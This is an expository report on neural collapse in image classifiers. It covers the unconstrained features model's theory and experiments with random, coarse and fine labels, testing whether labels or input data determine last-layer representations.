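# Do labels or input data determine neural network representations? The evidence from random and coarse labels

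## What does it mean to say that labels or inputs fix a network's representations?

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". The network first turns the photograph into a list of numbers, often several hundred long, and its last step computes the class from that list alone. This list is the input's representation. We can picture it as a point in space, where similar lists are nearby points.

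A network's representations depend on the inputs it is trained on and the labels that people attach to them. Researchers disagree about which of the two determines the final representations. Some think only the labels matter by the end of training, while others think regularities in the inputs, such as the fact that cats resemble one another and not trucks, have a lasting effect. Ordinary data cannot settle this, because the pictures labelled "cat" also look alike. The dispute also bears on the practical question of whether a network trained on coarse labels keeps distinctions that the labels leave out.

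### From an image to a label

*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) describes a classifier as two functions applied in sequence. All the layers except the final one compute a feature map, which sends an input $x$ to its representation $h(x)$. A linear classifier then computes $Wh(x)+b$, one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. In this literature, "last layer" usually means the layer that outputs $h(x)$, not the linear classifier after it, and this report uses the term that way from here on.

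For example, suppose the network is ResNet-18, a widely used image network, and the data is CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Then $h(x)$ has 512 entries and $W$ has ten rows, one per class. The linear classifier can separate classes only with flat boundaries, so the feature map must position images with different labels so that flat boundaries can separate them.

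The labels are one-hot vectors. With $K$ classes, the label for class $k$ is a list of $K$ numbers with a 1 in position $k$ and 0 everywhere else. Any two different labels are the same distance apart, so the label "cat" is no closer to "dog" than to "truck". If a trained network places cats nearer to dogs than to trucks, that difference did not come from the label encoding.

Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce a loss. The usual one is cross-entropy, which for an input of class $k$ with scores $z_1,\dots,z_K$ is

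$$-\log\frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j}\exp(z_j)}.$$

The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The loss is about 0.105 at a probability of 0.9 and about 0.010 at 0.99, and no finite scores bring it to zero. Most practitioners add weight decay to the loss, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared parameters, which stops the network from lowering the loss forever by scaling up its scores.

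A network can classify every training example correctly and still have loss left to reduce. Papyan and colleagues call the training after that point the terminal phase. They trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 350 epochs (passes through the training set) and counted the phase as starting at 99.9% training accuracy, since a few mislabelled images can prevent a network from reaching 100%.

### Neural collapse

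One might expect little to happen in the terminal phase, with nothing left to get right. Papyan and colleagues found otherwise. They followed the last-layer representations of training images across seven image datasets and three families of network, with equally many examples in each class and without data augmentation (training on altered copies of each image, such as crops and flips, that keep the original's label). Four things happened together, and they named the combination neural collapse:

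1. NC1, variability collapse. The representations of each class shrink towards their class mean.
2. NC2, convergence to a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF. Measured from the overall mean, the class means become equally long, and every pair of them forms the same angle, as wide as possible.
3. NC3, self-duality. The rows of $W$ line up with the class means, up to a common scale.
4. NC4, nearest class centre. The classifier's decision becomes the same as choosing the class with the nearest mean.

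NC1 and NC2 matter most in the dispute. Papyan and colleagues proved that when both hold exactly, NC3 and NC4 follow for two standard kinds of optimal linear classifier.

To measure NC1, write $h_{k,i}$ for the representation of the $i$-th of $n$ training examples in class $k$, $\mu_k$ for the mean of class $k$ and $\mu_G$ for the mean of everything. The within-class and between-class covariances are

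$$\Sigma_W=\frac{1}{nK}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_{k,i}-\mu_k)(h_{k,i}-\mu_k)^\top,\qquad \Sigma_B=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mu_k-\mu_G)(\mu_k-\mu_G)^\top,$$

and the usual measure compares the first with the second:

$$\mathrm{NC1}=\frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right).$$

The dagger marks the pseudo-inverse, which inverts $\Sigma_B$ along the directions in which the class means differ and is zero along all others. NC1 is therefore a ratio of noise to signal, so doubling every representation leaves it unchanged.

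For NC2, stack the centred class means $\mu_k-\mu_G$ as the rows of a matrix $M$. Then

$$\mathrm{NC2}=\left\|\frac{MM^\top}{\|MM^\top\|_F}-\frac{1}{\sqrt{K-1}}\left(I-\frac{1}{K}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right)\right\|_F,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The second term is the table of inner products that a perfect simplex ETF would have, scaled to size one, so NC2 is zero exactly when the class means form one. Not everyone applies the formula to the same object. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, put the classifier weights $W$ where $M$ stands here. Under NC3 the two versions agree, but short of full collapse they need not.

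Three classes are enough to see the shape. The definition that Papyan and colleagues give yields, for $K=3$, the vectors

$$\sqrt{\tfrac32}\left(\tfrac23,-\tfrac13,-\tfrac13\right),\quad \sqrt{\tfrac32}\left(-\tfrac13,\tfrac23,-\tfrac13\right),\quad \sqrt{\tfrac32}\left(-\tfrac13,-\tfrac13,\tfrac23\right).$$

Each has length 1. The inner product of any two is $\tfrac32\left(-\tfrac29-\tfrac29+\tfrac19\right)=-\tfrac12$, which is the cosine of 120 degrees. They also sum to zero, so they lie in a plane and point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. If the representations of each class scatter around their corner with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both directions of that plane, NC1 comes to about 0.013.

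The angle between class means shrinks as the number of classes grows. If every pair among $K$ unit vectors has the same cosine $c$, the squared length of their sum is $K+K(K-1)c$. This cannot be negative, so $c$ is at least $-1/(K-1)$, and the simplex ETF reaches that limit. The cosine is $-1/4$ (about 104 degrees) for five classes and $-1/9$ (about 96 degrees) for ten, and with many classes the means are close to perpendicular.

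Whether class means form a simplex ETF can depend on the point they are measured from. Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026), in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, studied a simplified model with one-hot labels, balanced classes and a squared-error loss. As they penalised the bias $b$ more heavily, the class means, measured from the origin, went from a simplex ETF to a set of perpendicular vectors. Perpendicular vectors of equal length become a simplex ETF again once one subtracts their average, so NC2 as defined above would not distinguish the two arrangements.

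The final geometry does not depend on what the classes contain. As Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) point out in *Structure Before Collapse*, a network in this state therefore places images of cars as far from trucks as from dogs. The standard theoretical account of collapse, the unconstrained features model, leaves the inputs out of the calculation altogether.

In *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance Discrimination*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2018) observed that a trained classifier given a picture of a leopard also gives high scores to "jaguar" and "cheetah", and a much lower one to "bookcase". They concluded that the similarity comes from the visual data and not from the labelling. Under complete collapse, no such ranking could exist for a training image, because every wrong class would get exactly the same score. So either the collapse was incomplete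 or the picture was not in the training set.

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) asked how to reconcile the roles of "the intrinsic structure of input distribution" and "the explicit structure of the labels" in determining last-layer representations.

### Breaking the tie between labels and inputs

To separate the two influences, experimenters keep the images and change the labels, and they have done it in four main ways.

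The most drastic change to the labels is to make them random. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and kept the new labels fixed throughout training. A network can memorise an arbitrary assignment only if it stays the same from one epoch to the next. Each "class" becomes a random sample of the whole dataset, with roughly as many cats in it as trucks. One network still fitted all the training labels, but its accuracy on test images was 9.78%, about what guessing gives with ten classes. On ImageNet, with over a million images and a thousand classes, training accuracy on random labels reached 95.20%. Zhang and colleagues also ran experiments that corrupted only a fraction of the labels, which gives a range from real labels to entirely random ones.

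Coarse labels merge classes. Yang and colleagues numbered the ten CIFAR-10 classes from 0 to 9 and used the remainder after division by five as the new label. This leaves five labels, each shared by two classes. Airplanes and dogs share one, for example, so the network is trained without any label that distinguishes them.

Yang and colleagues created fine labels by randomly assigning each image to one of two halves of its class, which turned ten labels into twenty. These labels still separate cats from trucks based on a real difference in the images, but the split between the two cat labels is random.

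The fourth method gives each image its own label. Wu and colleagues did this with ImageNet, creating about 1.2 million classes of one image each, and represented every image with 128 numbers. Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* that this task is much simpler than random labelling, because no two images share a label and the network never has to bring unrelated images together. Collapse theory is also less useful here, because a class with one image has no within-class variation to lose, and 1.2 million vectors cannot form a simplex ETF in 128 dimensions.

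The two views differ most clearly in their predictions for coarse and fine labels. Yang and colleagues compare them using a table of distances, in which the entry for original classes $i$ and $j$ is the average squared distance between a representation from $i$ and one from $j$. If coarse labels determine everything, the representations form five groups, with cosines of $-1/4$ between their means, and an airplane is as close to a dog as to another airplane. If the inputs determine the representations, there are still ten groups, and only the distances within an original class are small.

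With fine labels, the label view predicts twenty groups with pairwise cosines of $-1/19$, so one random half of the cats would be as far from the other half as from the trucks. The input view again predicts ten groups, with the two halves of each class overlapping.

Coarse labels are a fairer test than fine or random labels. A linear classifier can easily give two separate groups the same label, so a network can fit coarse labels perfectly with either arrangement, and both pure views remain possible. Two images with identical representations always get the same answer, so a network that has fitted the fine labels must have separated the two halves of each class to some degree. The same reasoning applies to random labels. Zero training error on fine or random labels therefore rules out the pure input view and leaves open only how much input structure remains.

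### Four claims under one name

"The labels determine the representations" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the next.

The weakest claim concerns the class means. NC2 describes only the positions of these $K$ averages, not those of individual inputs. The mean of the merged class "airplane and dog" could sit exactly on its corner of the simplex ETF while all the airplanes lie on one side of it and all the dogs on the other.

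A second claim is about the spread inside each class, which NC1 measures. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) defines collapse on the training set as the convergence of all training examples in a class to a single point as the number of training steps goes to infinity. Real training stops after finitely many steps and leaves some spread. That spread can shrink toward zero and still have a pattern related to the inputs, so a falling NC1 does not show that the inputs have no influence within a class.

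Papyan and colleagues formulated neural collapse for the last layer, and there is reason to expect earlier layers to behave differently. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, observe that cross-entropy directly trains the last layer to separate the classes, while any separation in earlier layers is a by-product. Hui and colleagues report preliminary evidence of a "cascading collapse" that reaches into earlier layers, and Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023), in *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, examined the means and covariances of representations layer by layer to see how far the pattern extends. Even if it extends some way back, the first layers could still encode much about the images that the labels do not require.

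The last claim is about inputs that the network did not train on. Hui and colleagues distinguish a weak form, in which the network maps every new input to one of the $K$ points, from a strong form, in which it maps each input to the right one. The strong form is hard to believe because the definition covers training sets of any size, so one could extract the best possible classifier from a network trained on ten examples. In their experiments, the training representations collapsed in many settings, but the test representations did not collapse in either sense.

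Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, seem to hold the opposite view. They argue that if two classes have collapsed on a large enough training set, new samples from those classes should collapse too. Much of the conflict comes from the definitions. Hui and colleagues fix the number of examples and let training time grow, while the argument of Galanti and colleagues relies on having many examples. Both positions are compatible with Hui and colleagues' finding that more training data brought the test representations closer to collapse, though not all the way. In the dispute over labels and inputs, it is therefore safer not to assume that a result about training images also holds for new ones. Zhu and colleagues give another reason for caution. They trained networks with three different optimisers and found collapse on the training data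 each time, but clearly different test accuracies.

### Probing

NC1 and NC2 measure the arrangement that collapse predicts. To find out whether a representation also holds information that is not in the labels, researchers use probing. They freeze the trained network and fit a simple classifier to its representations. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes for this purpose, since they can measure a layer without influencing the network. A linear probe has the same form as the network's final step, $Wh+b$, but with new weights. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, their probes' error fell from 99% on the raw input to 31% at the last block of layers.

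A probe can also use labels that the network wasn't trained on, and most experiments on this question use such probes. Researchers can train a network on coarse labels and probe for the original ten classes, or train it on random labels and probe for the real ones.

Nearest-neighbour probing needs no fitted weights. It finds the stored examples whose representations are closest to that of a new input and predicts the input's class by a vote among their labels. Anagnostidis and colleagues use the 20 nearest examples. Linear and nearest-neighbour probes can give different accuracies for the same network. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 with a separate label for each image, Wu and colleagues measured 75.4% accuracy with a linear classifier and 80.8% with nearest neighbours.

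Probe accuracy on a trained network should be compared with accuracy on the same network before training, rather than with chance. Anagnostidis and colleagues applied a nearest-neighbour probe to a ResNet-18 with random initial weights, and the probe classified 40.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. A network trained on random labels has therefore learned something about the images only if probe accuracy is higher than it was before training. A score between 10% and 40% means that training destroyed information that was easy to read at the start. Alain and Bengio warn that a probe with very many inputs can memorise its training set, which makes its training accuracy uninformative.

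Probe accuracy is also nearly insensitive to scale. Suppose airplanes and dogs share a label, and their representations end up separated by a thousandth of the distance between class means. A linear probe with large weights can still tell them apart perfectly, even though NC1 is close to zero. High probe accuracy shows that a distinction exists, but finding out how large it is requires measuring distances separately.

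## Why does the standard theory of collapse predict that labels alone decide?

Papyan and colleagues discovered neural collapse by measuring trained networks, but their measurements did not explain why it happens. A whole network is hard to analyse because the loss depends on its parameters through many nonlinear layers. Theorists usually avoid this difficulty by using the unconstrained features model, which keeps the final linear classifier, drops every layer before it, and treats the representation of each training example as a list of numbers that training can set directly.

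### A loss without the inputs

In *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020), Mixon, Parshall and Pi proposed the model and studied it with a squared-error loss and no penalties. In that version, many arrangements bring the loss to zero, and only some of them are collapsed. Mixon and colleagues ran gradient descent on three classes of three examples each. It came closer to collapse when its random starting values were closer to zero.

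Zhu and colleagues brought the model nearer to ordinary training by using cross-entropy and weight decay. With $K$ classes of $n$ examples each, and representations of $d$ numbers, the problem is

$$\min_{W,H,b}\;\frac{1}{Kn}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_k(Wh_{k,i}+b)+\frac{\lambda_W}{2}\|W\|_F^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\|H\|_F^2+\frac{\lambda_b}{2}\|b\|^2 .$$

Here $\ell_k$ is the cross-entropy loss for an example of class $k$, the columns of $H$ are the representations $h_{k,i}$, and the three $\lambda$s are positive constants that set the strength of the penalties.

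The input $x$ does not appear in this expression. A photograph enters only through its index $(k,i)$, which gives its label and its place in a list. If we replaced every cat photograph with random static, the problem and its solutions would stay the same.

The penalty on $H$ needs justification, because ordinary weight decay applies to a network's parameters and not to its representations. Zhu and colleagues point out that if the inputs have bounded size, small weights in every layer imply small representations, so weight decay limits $\|H\|_F$ indirectly. They also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with penalties on only the last-layer representations and the classifier. The network collapsed much as it did under ordinary weight decay, and reached 77.92% test accuracy, compared with 78.42% under ordinary weight decay.

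### Why examples with the same label coincide

Within-class collapse takes only a few lines to prove. Take any global minimiser and hold $W$ and $b$ at their optimal values. The objective then splits into a separate problem for each training example. For example $i$ of class $k$, the problem is to minimise

$$\phi_k(h)=\frac{1}{Kn}\left(\log\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{w_j^\top h+b_j}-w_k^\top h-b_k\right)+\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\|h\|^2,$$

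where $w_j$ is the $j$-th row of $W$, written as a column. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex, the next two terms are linear or constant, and the squared length is strictly convex. So $\phi_k$ is strictly convex. It also grows without limit as $h$ gets longer, which means that it has exactly one minimiser. Since $i$ does not occur in $\phi_k$, all $n$ examples of class $k$ have the same minimiser, and their representations are identical.

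The prediction depends on the penalty on the representations. Without it, you could add to any $h$ a vector that $W$ maps to zero without changing the loss, so the representations of two cats could differ by such a vector even at the minimum. With the penalty, any component of $h$ that $W$ maps to zero adds length without lowering the loss, so it must be zero at the minimum.

The same proof covers every relabelling of the data. If airplanes and dogs share a coarse label, the theory predicts that their representations collapse to a single point. It predicts the same for a cat and a truck that happen to get the same random label, and the difference between the pictures makes this no harder than collapsing two cats.

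### Why the class means form a simplex ETF

Once each class has collapsed, only the $K$ class means $\mu_k$ remain to be found. Put them in the columns of a matrix $\bar H$, and let $Z=W\bar H$, so that column $k$ of $Z$ holds the scores for class $k$ before the bias. The loss depends only on $Z$ and $b$. Many pairs of $W$ and $\bar H$ give the same $Z$, and the cheapest pair has penalty

$$\min_{W\bar H=Z}\left(\frac{\lambda_W}{2}\|W\|_F^2+\frac{n\lambda_H}{2}\|\bar H\|_F^2\right)=s\,\|Z\|_*,\qquad s=\sqrt{n\lambda_W\lambda_H}.$$

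The nuclear norm $\|Z\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $Z$. Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, used this rewriting to obtain a convex problem in the scores and the bias, and proved that the problem has only one minimiser.

The rest follows from symmetry. With equally many examples in each class, renaming the classes leaves the objective as it was. Because there is only one minimiser, renaming must leave that unchanged too, so $Z$ has one value along its diagonal and a single other value everywhere else. Adding the same number to all of an example's scores does not affect cross-entropy, and the penalty is smallest when the scores sum to zero. These conditions leave

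$$Z=a\,(KI-\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top)$$

with one unknown number $a$. In the cheapest factorisation, the inner products of the class means are proportional to the entries of $Z$. Each mean therefore has inner product $K-1$ with itself and $-1$ with every other mean, up to a common factor. The cosine between any two is $-1/(K-1)$, which is the simplex ETF.

Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives Hong and Ling's closed-form solution,

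$$a=\frac1K\log\left(\frac1s-K+1\right),$$

and at this solution the predicted probability of each wrong class is exactly $s$. For ten classes of 5,000 images, with $\lambda_W=10^{-3}$ and $\lambda_H=10^{-6}$, $s$ is about 0.0022 and the correct class gets about 98%. If $s$ is $1/K$ or more, the penalties outweigh anything the model could gain by separating the classes, and every representation is zero.

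The symmetry comes entirely from the labels, which are one-hot and equally frequent.

### What Zhu and colleagues proved

Zhu and colleagues' theorem on global minimisers requires balanced classes and $d\ge K$. Every global minimiser then satisfies

$$h_{k,i}=\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_W}{n\lambda_H}}\;w_k\quad\text{for every } i,$$

and the vectors $w_k$ form a simplex ETF up to scaling and rotation. The entries of the bias are all zero when $\lambda_b$ is positive. One equation thus gives the collapse of each class, the spacing of the means and their alignment with the classifier. The condition on $d$ is easy to meet in ordinary image classification, even on ImageNet, where a ResNet typically has 2,048 features for a thousand classes.

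Knowing what the best solutions look like does not guarantee that training finds one. The objective multiplies $W$ and $H$ together, so it is not convex in the two jointly, and gradient descent could in principle stop at a poor local minimum. Zhu and colleagues' second theorem rules this out for $d>K$ by showing that every critical point (where the gradient is zero) is either a global minimiser or a strict saddle. At a strict saddle, the objective curves downwards in at least one direction, and gradient descent from a random start almost surely escapes it.

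The proof relies on an unused direction in representation space. Since $W$ has $K$ rows and $d>K$, some direction $a\in\mathbb{R}^d$ satisfies $Wa=0$, and at a critical point every representation is also perpendicular to $a$. Moving $W$ and $H$ a small distance $\varepsilon$ along $a$ therefore changes the scores only by order $\varepsilon^2$, and we can choose the pattern of that change to reduce the loss as fast as possible. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores. If the largest singular value of $G$ exceeds $\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}$, the loss falls by more than the penalties rise, and the point is a strict saddle. Otherwise, the point is a global minimiser of the convex version of the problem, and so of the original.

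Zhu and colleagues conjectured that the landscape result also holds for $d=K$, and Gu and Shen (2024) proved this in *Geometric Analysis of Unconstrained Feature Models with d = K*. Under cross-entropy, the columns of $G$ sum to zero, which forces $W$ to have rank at most $K-1$ at any critical point. There is therefore an unused direction even when $d=K$.

Zhu and colleagues concluded from the landscape theorem that collapse does not depend on the training algorithm, and their runs with three optimisers agreed. But *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) found that networks trained with the optimiser Adam collapsed, while networks trained with its popular variant AdamW did not. Adam adds the weight-decay penalty to the loss, whereas AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step. The experimenters blended the two kinds of decay, holding the total at 0.0005, and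 identified the penalty inside the loss as the critical factor. Validation accuracy was similar for all the blends, so a network can classify well without collapsing. These results limit Zhu and colleagues' conclusion but do not contradict their theorem, because AdamW does not minimise the theorem's objective.

### Changing the labels changes the geometry

The model produces a simplex ETF for balanced, one-hot labels and other arrangements for other labels.

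The symmetry argument fails unless the classes are the same size, because renaming a large class as a small one changes the objective. The proof of within-class collapse doesn't use class sizes, so it still holds. Hong and Ling proved that when class sizes differ, the angles between class means depend on how many examples each class has, and that classes of equal size still share a regular pattern among themselves.

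Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022), in *Imbalance Trouble*, worked out the geometry for vanishingly small penalties. With $K$ classes, they give each example a target score of $1-1/K$ for the correct class and $-1/K$ for each of the others. The singular value decomposition of the resulting matrix, which splits it into perpendicular directions and their strengths, determines the class means and the classifier. In one of their cases, with two classes of 50 examples and two of 5, the means of the large classes are about 101 degrees apart and those of the small classes about 130 degrees apart, whereas every angle would be about 109.5 degrees if the four classes were balanced. When they trained a ResNet-18 on imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 and two simpler image datasets, its geometry approached the predicted one much faster than it approached a simplex ETF, although the match got worse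 as the imbalance grew.

Strong penalties can even merge classes. Suppose the large classes have $n_A$ examples each, the small ones $n_B$, and the whole dataset $N$. Hong and Ling proved that once $\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}$ exceeds $\sqrt{n_B}/N$, all the small classes share a single representation, however different their images are. They tested this with a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes of 500 images each and seven of 100. The small classes merged near the predicted value of 0.0045. The prediction for all ten classes was less accurate. They merged between 0.0086 and 0.0094, below the predicted 0.0102.

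Massion and colleagues studied the squared-error version of the model with balanced classes, but replaced the one-hot vectors with other lists of numbers. They proved that within-class collapse holds for any choice of label vectors, because replacing the representations of a class by their average never increases the loss or the penalty. The positions of the class means, however, depend on the labels. Rotating all the label vectors together rotates the classifier and leaves the representations unchanged, so only the labels' arrangement relative to one another matters. Such a rotation generally breaks NC3, the direct alignment of classifier and class means, though a weaker version that allows for a rotation always holds. Massion and colleagues leave open exactly which label vectors lead to a simplex ETF.

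Labels alone can make the representations of two classes similar. Suppose the label for cat is $(1,0,0)$, the label for dog is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2},0)$ and the label for truck is $(0,0,1)$. The cat and dog labels are 60 degrees apart, and both are perpendicular to the truck label. In the squared-error model with balanced classes, no bias and very small penalties, the class means for cat and dog are about 74 degrees apart, and the truck mean is perpendicular to both.

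Label smoothing, a more common change, moves a fraction $\delta$ of each one-hot label onto a uniform distribution over all the classes. Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024) solved the model for such labels in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* and found that the simplex ETF keeps its shape and only shrinks. The shape stays the same because smoothing gives every wrong class the same weight. With the penalties from the example above and $\delta=0.05$, their formula gives representations that are about 11% shorter. Guo and colleagues also found that smoothing led to faster and stronger collapse in networks trained on three image datasets.

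Mixup, by contrast, creates new label vectors. It averages two training images, and their labels, with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. Fisher, Meng and Papyan (2024), in *Pushing Boundaries*, adapted the unconstrained features model to this case, assuming that the classifier is a simplex ETF. In their model, mixtures of two images from the same class go to that class's corner, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Mixtures from different classes lie between the two corners, at a position that depends on $\lambda$. Fisher and colleagues saw the same broad pattern in trained networks, but on two of their three datasets the paths between corners did not have the predicted shape.

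Language models have rich labels, because all the words that follow a given context in the training text can be treated as that context's soft label. In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024), the representations of contexts followed by similar sets of words increasingly align during training, regardless of how frequent each word is. The analysis predicts this geometry from the text's co-occurrence patterns before any training. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) builds on the same soft-label treatment. Two contexts can have similar representations because similar words follow them, even if the contexts have no words in common. Structure that looks like meaning can therefore come from the labels, so it isn't automatically evidence for the input view.

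### Does the conclusion carry over to real networks?

In all these variants, the labels determine the geometry because the model contains nothing else that distinguishes one training example from another. The model assumes that the geometry is independent of the inputs, so theorems proved in it are not evidence for that independence.

The usual justification is that modern networks are overparameterised. They have enough parameters to approximate almost any function, so they should be able to give the training examples any representations at all. Mixon and colleagues add the condition that no two training inputs are identical. If the same photograph appears twice with different labels, the theoretical model gives it two different representations, which a real network cannot do.

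Even if a network can produce the collapsed arrangement, that arrangement may not be the best one for it. The unconstrained features model penalizes the length of the representations, while ordinary weight decay penalizes the size of the parameters. Zhu and colleagues argue that small weights imply small representations. However, small representations may still require large weights. Bringing the representations of two similar cats together might take only modest weights, while bringing those of a particular cat and a particular truck together, and keeping both away from those of nearly identical images with other labels, might take much larger ones. The unconstrained features model gives both tasks the same penalty. A real network might therefore collapse only partially when the labels group dissimilar images and separate similar ones.

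Training also follows a different path in the model than in a network. Each representation in the model moves independently, whereas a network's representations all depend on shared parameters, so an update that moves the representation of one cat usually moves those of similar cats too. Thrampoulidis and colleagues describe the unconstrained features model as equivalent to a two-layer linear network in which the $i$-th input is a list with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. All such inputs are perpendicular and equally far apart. The model can therefore be read as training on data with no input structure, so it is not surprising that the result shows none.

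The landscape theorem has the same limitation. It guarantees that there are no bad local minima in $W$ and $H$, but a network has to reach its representations through the layers that the model removes. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this requires those layers to be easy to train, and that deep networks are often hard to train. They also note that successful methods for training deep networks are designed to preserve distances between inputs from one layer to the next, whereas collapse discards them.

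Hong and Ling (2024), in *Beyond Unconstrained Features*, object that studying collapse in this model is more or less studying optimisation, because replacing $h(x)$ with an arbitrary vector removes the link between the data and the labels. When they restored the inputs in a two-layer network, even a very wide one did not always collapse. *CÆNL* (2026) similarly argues that the model precisely links an objective to its best geometry but does not explain how a finite network learns its features.

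The model still predicts a good deal about real networks. In their earlier work on imbalance, Hong and Ling compared the class scores of trained networks with the model's exact solution. The relative error settled at about 0.04 for one network on a mildly imbalanced dataset, and at about 0.1 for another on a more imbalanced one. Errors this small mean the model gets something right about last-layer class means, even though it leaves out the images. But these networks were trained on true labels, where images of one class already resemble one another, so we can't tell from the agreement whether the images helped. To test their assumption more strictly, Zhu and colleagues trained networks on random labels.

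## What did Zhu and colleagues find when they trained on random labels?

Researchers had known for several years before Zhu and colleagues' 2021 test that large networks can fit random labels. Zhang and colleagues could train on random labels with the same settings they used for the true labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer. They had expected it to stall or slow down badly. Even a perceptron (a plain network in which each unit feeds every unit in the next layer) with one hidden layer of 512 units fitted 99.34% of the random CIFAR-10 labels.

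This is possible because the networks have enough parameters. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ parameters can fit any labels on any $n$ distinct inputs of $d$ numbers each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so 103,072 parameters are enough, and one of the networks they trained had about 1.65 million. The proof does not guarantee that training will find suitable parameters, and weight decay can prevent this. Most of the random-label runs used no weight decay. With it, some architectures still fitted the labels, but AlexNet, an older image network, failed to converge.

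Zhang and colleagues wanted to know why networks do well on new data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes from their work that the usual training procedure generalises well on true labels even though the set of functions it can reach is not simple. A network's good test accuracy therefore can't come from an inability to memorise.

Zhu and colleagues measured losses and accuracies, which show that a network has separated the random classes but not how it has arranged the images. When they also replaced the photographs with random pixels, the network began to fit the random labels sooner than it did with real photographs. They suggest that natural images of one category lie closer together than random pixels do, which makes it harder to give them arbitrary labels. So the inputs affected how quickly the network memorised the labels, even though the labels carried no information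 about the inputs.

### The experiment

Zhu and colleagues wanted to test the main assumption of the unconstrained features model, that a large enough network can give its training images any representations. If collapse happens only because images in the same class already look alike, random labels should prevent it.

The images do little to separate randomly labeled classes. Let $v$ be the total variance of the representations under any feature map that does not depend on the random labels, such as the network at its random starting weights. Each random class is a sample of about 5,000 images from the same pool, so its mean differs from the overall mean only by chance, with an average squared distance of about $0.9v/5000$. The variance within classes is close to $v$, so before training it is about 5,600 times the variance between classes. Collapse requires this ratio to fall to nearly zero.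 With true labels the ratio starts lower, because cats share features that trucks lack.

Zhu and colleagues replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one. They trained four-layer perceptrons and ResNet-18 networks of several widths, where width means the number of units or channels in a layer. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the parameters on small batches of images, with a learning rate of 0.01 and weight decay of $10^{-4}$. During training, they tracked NC1, NC2, NC3 and the percentage of training images the network misclassified.

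The sufficiently large networks reached zero training error, as expected from Zhang and colleagues' result. Among both the perceptrons and the ResNets, wider networks tended to have lower training error and stronger collapse. In memorising the random labels, the large networks brought unrelated images with the same label together and spread the class means apart. They could have fitted the labels without this collapse, because scattered representations are enough as long as flat boundaries separate the classes.

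Zhu and colleagues concluded that overparameterisation is crucial for collapse "while the input plays minimal influence". Yang and colleagues later described the experiment as empirical support for the claim that labels alone determine collapse, a claim they then disputed.

The experiment rules out the explanation that collapse depends on the images of a class resembling one another, because here they didn't. But the design doesn't support the claim of "minimal influence", since Zhu and colleagues changed the labels and the width of the networks while keeping the same photographs. Measuring the influence of the inputs directly would require holding the labels fixed, changing the images and comparing the resulting representations. Zhang and colleagues had made that kind of change, but they looked at the loss rather than the representations.

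The speed of collapse is also hard to compare with ordinary training, because the paper's standard SGD runs on true labels used five times the learning rate and five times the weight decay of the random-label runs. A difference between the curves could come from the settings, the labels or both.

### Further tests with the true labels

Zhu and colleagues also compared a penalty on the representations with ordinary weight decay on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Test accuracy was 99.57% with the representation penalty and 99.60% with weight decay, an even smaller gap than on CIFAR-10. They set $\lambda_W$ and $\lambda_b$ to 0.01 and $\lambda_H$ to 0.00001, without much tuning.

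Zhu and colleagues compared the optimisers SGD, Adam and L-BFGS, the last of which estimates the curvature of the loss to choose its steps. They trained a ResNet-18 with each for 200 epochs on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, without data augmentation. Every network collapsed, but test accuracy differed. They explain this by pointing out that infinitely many networks can give the same collapsed representations on a training set and still treat new images differently.

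In another experiment, they set the final classifier to a simplex ETF before training and never updated it. A simplex ETF spaces all classes equally, so the classifier can't reflect that cats look more like dogs than like trucks. The networks collapsed as before and matched the accuracy of those with trained classifiers, so equal spacing apparently doesn't reduce accuracy on these datasets. One of the networks with a fixed classifier, a ResNet-50, reached about 95% on CIFAR-10 with data augmentation.

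All these tests used true labels, so they cannot show whether the inputs helped.

### What remains open

The results for the narrower networks are hard to interpret. Under complete collapse, the classifier assigns each training image to the nearest class mean and makes no training errors, so a network that still misclassifies some training images cannot have collapsed completely. Width may be linked to collapse mainly because wider networks are better able to fit the labels. Testing whether width matters beyond that would require comparing networks of different widths that had all reached zero training error.

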